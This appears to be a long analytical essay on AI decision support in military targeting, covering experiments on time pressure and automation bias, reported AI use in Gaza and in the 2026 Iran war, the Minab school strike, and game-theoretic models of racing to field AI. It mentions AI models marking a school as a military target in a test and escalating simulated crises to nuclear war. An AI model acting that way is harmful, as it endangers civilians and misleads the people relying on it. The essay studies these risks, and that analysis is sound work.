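Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with a recommendation from an AI. After each decision they rated how responsible they felt, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. The study reported differences in attack rates only between kinds of scenario, such as those with and without a risk to civilians. With 36 people, it could easily have missed a modest effect on decisions. The AI gave no reasons, so the experiment could not test how people use an explanation in four seconds.

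*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested explanations in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were reluctant to follow the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanatory features reduced this reluctance and led to what the abstract calls more thoughtful evaluations.

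*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky ran with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, but this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong.

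These results count against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. Adding detail made people readier to approve strikes on a machine's advice, which is an improvement only if the advice is right. The published findings cover the source of the advice and its level of detail, but not how long people had to read it.

### Experiments with a clock

The closest evidence on explanations and deadlines together comes from civilians. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with software recommending one. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. A fuller display of the software's reasoning improved accuracy but did not cancel the harm from the shorter limit.

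Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran a related experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 missions of up to 25 seconds. The software's advice was right 75% of the time. A fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, so a careful reader could spot an omission. Among students who saw no confidence labels, the fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91%, but rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%. Per 100 missions, these students accepted about four or five more good recommendations with the fuller display, but still accepted about seven of the 25 bad ones.

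Half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The labels were reliable, since the software was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident, but they brought no overall gain. Students rejected 74% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat" confident but only 64% of that labelled "highly" confident. The officer's 0.91 could likewise make the rare confident mistake harder to catch.

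The benefit of fuller displays varies somewhat between studies. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 students completed 150 missions of the same kind. This time the fuller display made them faster but no more accurate, and letting them choose how much detail to see did not help.

The best measurement of how a countdown clock affects acceptance of wrong advice comes from an older study, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). It had 316 people in the United States prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, each with a one-line reason. Some participants saw a clock that counted down 60 seconds for each patient and turned red when the time ran out. The best medicine scored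 1 and the second-best 0.5.

| Help from the AI | Average score, no clock | Average score, clock | Poor advice accepted, no clock | Poor advice accepted, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the advice first, time pressure raised their acceptance of poor advice, meaning wrong or second-best medicines, by 18 percentage points. Yet people under time pressure still did far better with advice than without it, so a commander who looked only at average results would want the AI more under pressure. Those averages hide the additional mistakes people make when the AI is wrong. In targeting, some of those cases involve civilian vehicles, such as bakers' vans. Making people answer before they saw the advice reduced the problem but added about 14 seconds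 per puzzle under time pressure.

Swaroop and colleagues did not vary the explanation itself, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a short explanation from the effect of having little time to think. In their earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without time pressure. They accepted poor advice 51% of the time without it and 56% with it, a difference that could have been chance. But people who had worked under time pressure kept answering quickly after it was removed. If officers behave the same way, habits from urgent strikes could carry over to decisions with no deadline.

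A more recent study of medical image analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a smaller effect in the same direction. Under time pressure, an index of how much the 28 participants relied on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Taking more time does not solve the problem by itself, though. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who faced higher stakes took longer over their decisions but still tended to defer more to wrong advice.

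Longer written explanations can also mislead. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how tutors and people recruited online responded to wrong AI suggestions. People who saw the suggestions made more mistakes than a control group without AI, whether the suggestions came as labels alone, with written reasons or with highlighted passages. Expertise helped only a little. With labels alone, tutors followed the wrong suggestions 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%.

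### When a short cue is enough

Experts in other fields make good decisions on very little information. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) notes that emergency doctors often rely on rules of thumb because they have little time and incomplete information, though their decisions remain open to bias. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that trained judgement and intuition can make up for much of what an opaque system leaves unexplained. In their example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a user catches the mistake by reviewing the video, without knowing why the system made it.

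Experiments reported by the Australian Army Research Centre lend some support to this view. AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they trusted what they could see for themselves. But an officer at a headquarters often sees only what the system supplies. The picture of the truck doesn't show what is in the warehouse, and if the software has combined it with intercepted calls that the officer can't hear, there is less that a trained officer can check. Wood and Rebera's case is also philosophical, and they treat judgement as a resource that can run out. In a separate paper, *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) warns that explanations can make a system seem less prone to mistakes than it is.

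A short warning about the system's errors may help the officer more than a short reason for its recommendation. A reason such as "Shape and location match known launcher" only supports accepting the recommendation. The officer can read "Often mistakes flatbeds beside warehouses for launchers" in about two seconds and know what to look for. Developers can write such warnings from test results without understanding how the model works internally, provided they have tested it on similar scenes.

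The evidence for such warnings is encouraging but limited. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes an experiment with a simulated aid that sometimes raised false alarms. Participants who saw it make errors then distrusted even a reliable version, unless they had read a sentence on why it might err, such as that the shading from a tree can look human. The note kept people from abandoning a good aid, but this does not show that it would help them catch the aid's mistakes. An exploratory study in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) addresses mistakes more directly. People followed wrong advice less often when the explanation was more noticeable, and they did not follow it when they knew that the AI was wrong.

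Warnings also have drawbacks. In the vehicle task, the "somewhat confident" label led the students to reject more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice. An officer who sees the same warning beside every truck will presumably stop reading it.

No display can give a full explanation in four seconds, but developers could reduce the risk that an officer takes a short reason for a complete one. They could print "approximate reason" beside any reason that comes from a stand-in, and withhold the reason wherever the stand-in and the model disagree. The officer with 200 recommendations would then see about 20 without a reason, and could judge those vehicles from the picture alone or leave them for someone with more time.

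## How much checking fast targeting leaves time for

An officer who reads the warning "often mistakes flatbeds beside warehouses for launchers" still needs time to act on it, by asking for a newer picture or calling an analyst. The argument's second premise is that combat leaves time only for short explanations and brief checks. How far this is true depends on what sets the deadline. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call a shortage of time inherent when events impose it, as with a missile already in flight, and induced when commanders press people to decide at the pace of their machines. Commanders cannot slow the missile, but they can reduce an induced shortage by asking for fewer strikes or assigning more people to check them.

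### Under 30 minutes to confirm a nuclear attack

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In that time a government has to detect the launch, confirm that it is real and choose a response. The major nuclear powers seem to agree that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have not ruled out using AI to spot launches in sensor data. Supporters expect AI to make fewer errors and give leaders more time to think.

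Amoroso and colleagues reply that checking the AI's alarm can use up the time it saves:

time to decide = flight time − time to raise the alarm − time to verify it

Suppose a missile takes 28 minutes to arrive, and the present system needs 6 minutes to raise the alarm and 5 to verify it. Leaders have 17 minutes left. An AI system that raises the alarm in 2 minutes gives them 21, provided verification still takes 5. If the staff can't tell why the AI raised the alarm and need 10 minutes to verify it, leaders have 16 minutes, one less than with the present system.

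The objection therefore holds only if the AI's alarm takes longer to check than the present system's, which staff also have to verify. If a separate radar can confirm either alarm equally fast, the AI's head start is a real gain. Amoroso and colleagues give reasons to expect the AI's alarm to take longer to check. Good test results don't establish that a particular alarm is correct, a learned model can make mistakes that no person would make, and its opacity slows down anyone who tries to question it.

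Acting on an alarm without checking it would be reckless, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of an attack in any year is one in a thousand. Over a thousand years, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

People can sometimes check an alarm quickly using what they already know. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov could doubt the alarm without understanding the satellites' software because he knew something about nuclear war that the software didn't take into account.

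### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known reports of induced time scarcity concern Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They come from investigations that *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, based on anonymous sources in the Israeli military. The investigations describe three systems: the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommended places to bomb; Lavender, which marked individuals as suspected militants; and Where's Daddy, which tracked marked people to their homes.

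One source said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. A team of specialists had to approve or reject the proposed targets, and a member of the targeting division said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another source said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the person was male. According to the same investigation, about 10% of Lavender's markings were errors, and some of the people wrongly marked had little or no connection to a militant group.

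The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, denying that it used any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. It has not published records that would settle the dispute. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that using the systems broke the duty of precautions, but they call that use "alleged", and their conclusion depends on the anonymous testimony being accurate.

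If the testimony is accurate, the review could not have caught most of the errors, because a reviewer who checks only whether a person is male will approve an attack on any man marked by mistake. *+972* reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. At an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake.

Longer reviews also seem to have been feasible. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,200 hours, which 50 reviewers could finish in a little over 15 working days. Ten minutes may still be far too short to establish that someone is a fighter. But an army that has been fighting for weeks can find 50 reviewers, so a shortage of review time would come from decisions about staffing and output.

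Amoroso and colleagues also describe an incentive to approve the system's recommendations. An officer who wrongly overrides the system takes the blame personally, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the machine. If a superior counts approvals, a careful reviewer also looks slow. These pressures would exist even if the reviewer fully understood how the software reached its recommendations.

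### Experiments on automation bias in security settings

Such conditions encourage automation bias. Amoroso and colleagues explain it with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on quick judgements. People build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. The proposed targets are listed on the screen, while reasons to doubt any of them take effort to find. The machine's answer also acts as an anchor, so even people who disagree with it end up closer to it than they would have been alone.

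The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards distrusting it. People who knew a little about it were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

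If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them worse at catching the machine's mistakes, by moving them from mild distrust to unjustified confidence. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the participants already had their knowledge of AI, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in ways that no course would change. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

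Shereshevsky's team, by contrast, found no automation bias among Israeli military personnel. They are the more relevant group, so the result should lower confidence that trained officers naturally defer to machines. But neither experiment included a superior who counted approvals or a queue of several hundred more targets. The laboratory evidence that deadlines make people accept bad advice is stronger, though it comes from civilians. If time pressure affected reviewers as it affected people in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment who saw the AI's advice first, reviewers would approve 18 more of every 100 bad targets.

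### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, which by then included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to the defence publication War on the Rocks, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

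Accounts differ on what Claude did. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. A New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

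How long people could spend on each target depends on how many of them were checking:

time per target = number of review teams × period ÷ number of targets

| Pace | One team | 50 teams in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 4 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000 targets in a day | 86 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in a day | 17 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds | 3 minutes |

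War on the Rocks reports that the Maven programme says it has reached 5,000 targets in a day, and that intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a force would need 1,200 teams on duty at once to give each target 72 minutes, and perhaps three times as many to cover day and night.

The real figures could be better or worse than these averages. Central Command has not said how many people reviewed targets on the first day. Staff could also have examined many of the targets long before then, since a headquarters keeps files on an enemy's bases for years. So hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours doesn't prove that anyone rushed. The number of reviewers matters as much as the speed of the software, but armed forces publish the speed far more readily.

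Maven's error rate affects how long a proper check takes. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. A reviewer who wants to match the analysts' accuracy has to study the picture almost as closely as they would without Maven, which uses up much of the time saved. The figures date from 2024, and War on the Rocks points out that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed. The figures also cover only the labelling of objects in pictures, so they don't imply that 40% of the strikes on Iran hit the wrong target.

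### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. Just Security notes that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to use in this war.

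The school stood next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite pictures show that a wall separating them went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the school's outdoor play area has been visible on Google Earth since 2017. The school also had its own website.

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. That finding rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the compound, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*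 reports that the US State Department gave the findings no credibility. About nine months into the war, the Pentagon had still not published its own inquiry, according to ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026).

Leaks provide the best account of how the school came to be a target. Central Command built the coordinates from outdated records supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting platform carried alerts to re-verify old records, and that senior commanders set them aside. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays the report's explanation that analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones until last. "It was obviously old info," one source said. Two sources told CNN that commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", in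 a rush to supply targets at the start of the war (CNN, via KEYT). An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note never reached the database behind the strike list, The Decoder reports.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former officials said the same in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But in September, Bloomberg reported that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, and that some Central Command staff had leaned too heavily on Maven to select targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* relays this report and includes a response from Palantir, which makes Maven. Palantir said that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it is not responsible for the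 underlying data. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes a person made the final decision.

These accounts can all be true. Maven could have recommended the site because an old record called it a naval facility, and an officer could have approved it because Maven recommended it. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, call it increasingly certain that Claude identified the school as a target, but later reporting doesn't support this. Nobody has established publicly whether Claude handled the site at all, who approved the strike, how long that person looked at it or what the screen showed. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old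 and new satellite pictures, which would probably have revealed the wall.

From what is known, opacity explains little of the failure. The alerts were understandable, and the commanders who dismissed them overrode a computer's warning, which is the opposite of automation bias. If Bloomberg is right, other staff on the same operation trusted the computer too much. People in a hurry may accept output that lets them go ahead and discount warnings to stop.

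The shortage of time came from the force's own demand for targets. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and the school was a fixed building. Planners had good reasons to strike missile launchers and air defences at once, before Iran could move them, but they could have waited for a new picture of a building misfiled as a naval facility. It remains unclear whether Maven's speed created the demand for targets or commanders would have wanted as many on the first day without it.

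The US military had lost some of its checking capacity before the war with Iran started. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. At Central Command, a team of ten shrank to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts. Because these cuts came the year before the war, they count against a simple version of the argument from combat pressure, in which armed forces start with adequate checks and lose them once fighting begins.

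### When speed leaves more time for care

Faster software could in principle make targeting more careful by giving staff more time to check targets. Semafor describes Maven as cutting hours or days of planning to minutes, but whether staff spend the time saved on checking depends on how many targets their commanders want.

Suppose a headquarters has ten teams that each work eight hours, giving it 80 team-hours a day. Preparing a target takes four hours and checking it takes one, so the teams complete 16 targets a day. Software then cuts preparation to 15 minutes. If the commander still wants 16 targets a day, the teams can check each one for four hours and 45 minutes. If the commander wants 64, each gets the same one-hour check as before. At 200 targets a day, the check shrinks to nine minutes, even though the software works as promised.

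Faster targeting leaves more time to check each target when the number of targets stays fixed, or when the number of reviewers grows with it. A force that believes victory depends on striking faster than the enemy will find it hard to limit the number of targets. It could still hire more reviewers, who cost little compared with cruise missiles, although training them takes longer than updating software.

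Software can also do some of the checking. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is evidence that a force can add checks during a war, at least after a disaster. A recent test gives reason for caution about how well the new checks work.

Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave several of them satellite pictures of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025 that plainly showed the wall, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. The test doesn't show that Claude had any part in the strike, and an instruction to find military targets may push a model to mark something. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. If a headquarters had relied on such a model to catch the mistake,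 the model would probably have repeated it.

A much simpler program might have done better. Without any learned model, it could compare each target's coordinates with public maps of schools and hospitals and check the date of the latest picture on file. Checking 1,000 targets would take a computer seconds. Suppose the program flagged 50 of them as too close to a school or unexamined for too long. If 50 teams each spent two hours reviewing one flagged site, those strikes would be delayed by two hours. But the Pentagon's platform already flagged old records on the first day of the war, so the program would help only if commanders could not dismiss its flags to save time.

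## When an advantage over an enemy seems worth the risk

The third premise of the argument from combat pressure is that a technological edge, meaning a more capable system than the enemy's or earlier access to one, seems worth extra risk. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who set aside the alerts before the Minab strike acted as if striking first mattered more than checking. Some armed forces clearly reason this way, because the US defence secretary has told his forces in writing to do so. It is less clear whether the reasoning is sound or how far down the ranks people follow it.

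### The argument for speed

The most direct official statement comes from a Pentagon AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sent to his senior leaders and commanders on 9 January 2026. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

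Hegseth expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, because new commercial models appear so quickly that a force using last year's has already lost part of its lead. In his view, the force that learns fastest will win, and people learn by using the systems. He therefore wants small teams to give operators AI, collect feedback within days and send out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. He thinks failures along the way speed up the learning. To remove delays, he ordered the newest models into use within 30 days of public release and set up a board that can waive internal requirements.

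He gave no figures for either of the risks he compared. He also signed the memorandum seven weeks before the United States attacked Iran. American officials therefore had orders to accept wartime risks before that war began, which suggests that the expectation of war can also lower standards.

Others defend adopting AI quickly on the ground that caution also harms people. Panter, in *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, warns against expecting too much of AI, but also argues that extreme scepticism could give the advantage to less scrupulous rivals. Several studies found that off-the-shelf language models escalated simulated crises unpredictably, often to nuclear war. Panter reports that instructing a model to be cautious or to consider de-escalation significantly reduced the problem. If faults are this easy to correct, fielding an imperfect system is less dangerous than critics fear, but researchers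 had to test the models to discover this fault.

Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000, provides some of the best evidence for the value of speed. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a US Army War College article, cites open-source trackers that recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, many on equipment worth millions. Sanctions limited the parts the manufacturer could buy, so it built a cheap weapon and altered it within weeks when operators reported problems. Western programmes typically take five to ten years. Ruzic concludes that the United States could lose to forces that adapt faster, even if its own algorithms are better.

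This evidence covers the benefits of fast fielding much better than its drawbacks. The Lancet's 77.7% hit rate is a Russian claim, and Ruzic notes that secrecy prevents anyone from checking how often the weapon fails. Hegseth wants everyone to have the newest models, whereas Ruzic recommends cheap weapons that engineers can repair quickly, with the Pentagon accepting more risk "in controlled channels".

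### A model with two sides

A simple model shows when the argument for speed works. Two hostile forces each have an AI system that they have not finished testing, and each has to decide whether to field it now or wait. A force gains v if it alone fields its system and loses v if only its enemy does. A force that fields its system also bears the expected harm from failure, c, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a failure that does 40 points of harm makes c equal to 4.

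| One side's result | Enemy waits | Enemy fields |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | −v |
| It fields | v − c | −c |

If both field, their advantages cancel out and each side is left with its own failures.

Suppose v is 10 and c is 4. If the enemy waits, fielding brings 6 and waiting brings 0. If the enemy fields, fielding brings −4 and waiting brings −10. Fielding is better either way, so both sides field and end up with −4, although both would have had 0 if they had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Officers on both sides could foresee this result and still field, because waiting alone would be worse.

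In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals let machines make faster decisions, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre, 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*).

Now suppose the system is more dangerous and c is 12. A side that fields it alone gets −2, which is worse than waiting. If the enemy fields it, a side gets −12 by fielding it too and −10 by going without. Both sides therefore wait, even without a treaty or trust between them.

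But the force that fields the system might not bear all of c. If half of the 12 falls on civilians and neither force counts that half, each counts only 6. Since 6 is less than 10, both again field their systems. Each force loses 6, and civilians lose another 6 for each system, although the technology is as dangerous as it was when both sides waited.

In this model, a side fields an AI system whenever v is greater than the part of c that the side takes into account. Hegseth is in effect claiming that v is greater than c for military AI in general, but his strategy covers everything from drone swarms to office software. An assistant that processes leave requests does little harm when it fails and gives little advantage over an enemy when it works. For a targeting system, both v and c can be large, and it is not obvious which is larger.

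Forces choose how long to test a system as well as whether to field it. Suppose two more months of testing would cut c from 4 to 1. If a force loses half a point for each month without the system, the testing loses 1 point and saves 3, so it is worth doing. If the force loses 2 points a month, the testing loses 4 and saves 3, so a commander has reason to skip it. Fighting can raise the monthly loss, so a test that is worthwhile in peace can be too slow in war.

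### Races with several competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets competitors choose how much safety to give up, whereas the two-sided model treats safety as a single choice. In the paper's model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind a rival's success, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

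If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams are only half as hostile, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

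More information increases the danger. For two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own skill, or once everyone's skill is public. When skills are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead in skill divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. A leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions because the team behind could overtake it by neglecting safety.

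Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be so powerful that only the winner's choices mattered. Military systems rarely work like this. The second army to fit its drones with a learned tracker still benefits from it. But as in their model, a small cut in safety can change who is ahead in a close, hostile contest.

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes the competition between countries over military AI as a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. He argues that it was not an arms race as scholars define the term. One standard definition requires rival states to raise their military spending by more than 10% a year. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. His main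 concern about fielding AI is a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which forces skip tests to avoid falling behind.

Scharre's evidence comes from peacetime. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect because of pressure to meet its schedule. The same effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed the reduced testing on a funding deadline. Scharre expects competition to add to existing pressures, and thinks the risk could become particularly acute in wartime. Slow development does not reassure him either, because the F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight even though it took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment.

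Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, focused on accidents in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that superiority can deter an enemy's attack but not a malfunction. New technology also spreads quickly to forces that spend less on safety, and their accidents can harm others. In the two-sided model, suppose each side's failures also take 3 points from its enemy. With v at 10 and c at 4, each side's result when both field their systems drops from −4 to −7. Each side still does better by fielding, because holding back would not prevent the enemy's accidents.

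Danzig wanted the United States to design systems that recover well from failure and to work with its opponents on reducing accidents, but he did not conclude that it should slow down. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Pentagon needed "to get out of bed" on AI. He also doubted that anyone could estimate the risks reliably. If he is right, a force that wants the system can only guess at the risks, and it has reason to guess low.

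### Why forces hold back

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose work on automation bias came up earlier, once oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that militaries tend to be conservative about weapons out of self-interest. An unreliable weapon by definition doesn't work well, and its users may die if it fails. In the model's terms, the people who decide bear c.

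In Iraq in 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in automatic mode shot down an American jet and killed its pilot. The Army then switched its Patriot batteries to manual firing and gave up little advantage by doing so. According to War on the Rocks, this switch would probably not have been possible against a stronger enemy.

The fullest account of such resistance is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by a former Army aviation officer. It groups the obstacles under technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Replicator, a Pentagon programme launched in 2023, was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years but delivered only hundreds in that time. During the US Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off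 installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. This is one official's account of one ship, but it contradicts the third premise, because combat was the captain's reason to wait.

Users' doubts about a system do not always reach the institution's leaders. Steckler served in a unit that paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took too long to launch and could not fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025 and published papers praising it as late as 2024. Army culture rewarded people who reported success and gave junior leaders few ways to report failure.

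A large war would remove many of the obstacles to adopting AI. Steckler expects political and bureaucratic resistance to collapse first, and military culture to change once commanders see what they lose by using old methods. But he doubts that any commander would field equipment that put their own troops at unacceptable risk, so he expects wartime pressure to favour cheap, simple weapons in large numbers. Ukraine, which has been fighting for its survival, trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 even though guidance software was increasingly available.

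Being first may also matter less than Hegseth supposes. Steckler draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that states gain a lasting military advantage by spreading a technology widely, not just by inventing it. A new drone helps little until units have trained with it, organised supplies for it and learned which tasks it does well. If that takes a year, three months of testing in that year need not delay its effective use.

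This argument is weaker for software that fits into work a headquarters already does. An official cited by Steckler said that image recognition let Maven's users process 1,000 targets a day, up from under 100, and that Claude later raised this to 5,000. The gain came without a new kind of unit or supply chain. Decision-support systems can therefore spread faster than autonomous weapons, and their users lose more by delaying them for testing.

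### How large the advantage is

The pressure to field a system early depends on how much the advantage is worth, and armed forces have often overestimated their advantages. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) describes the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one new weapon will bring a lasting advantage because the enemy won't find a way to counter it. In the early 1970s, the United States deployed missiles that each carried several warheads for separate targets. American policymakers assumed that the Soviet Union could not match the technology for a generation. The Soviets soon matched it, and their larger missiles carried more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis.

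In the model, v depends on how long the advantage lasts. Suppose it is worth 2.5 points a year. Planners who expect it to last four years put v at 10, which exceeds the loss of 4 from failure, so they field the system. If the enemy catches up after one year, v was only 2.5 and fielding the system was a mistake by the planners' own reckoning. Ruzic's account of quick Russian adaptation supports fielding systems quickly, but it also implies that any single advantage will be short.

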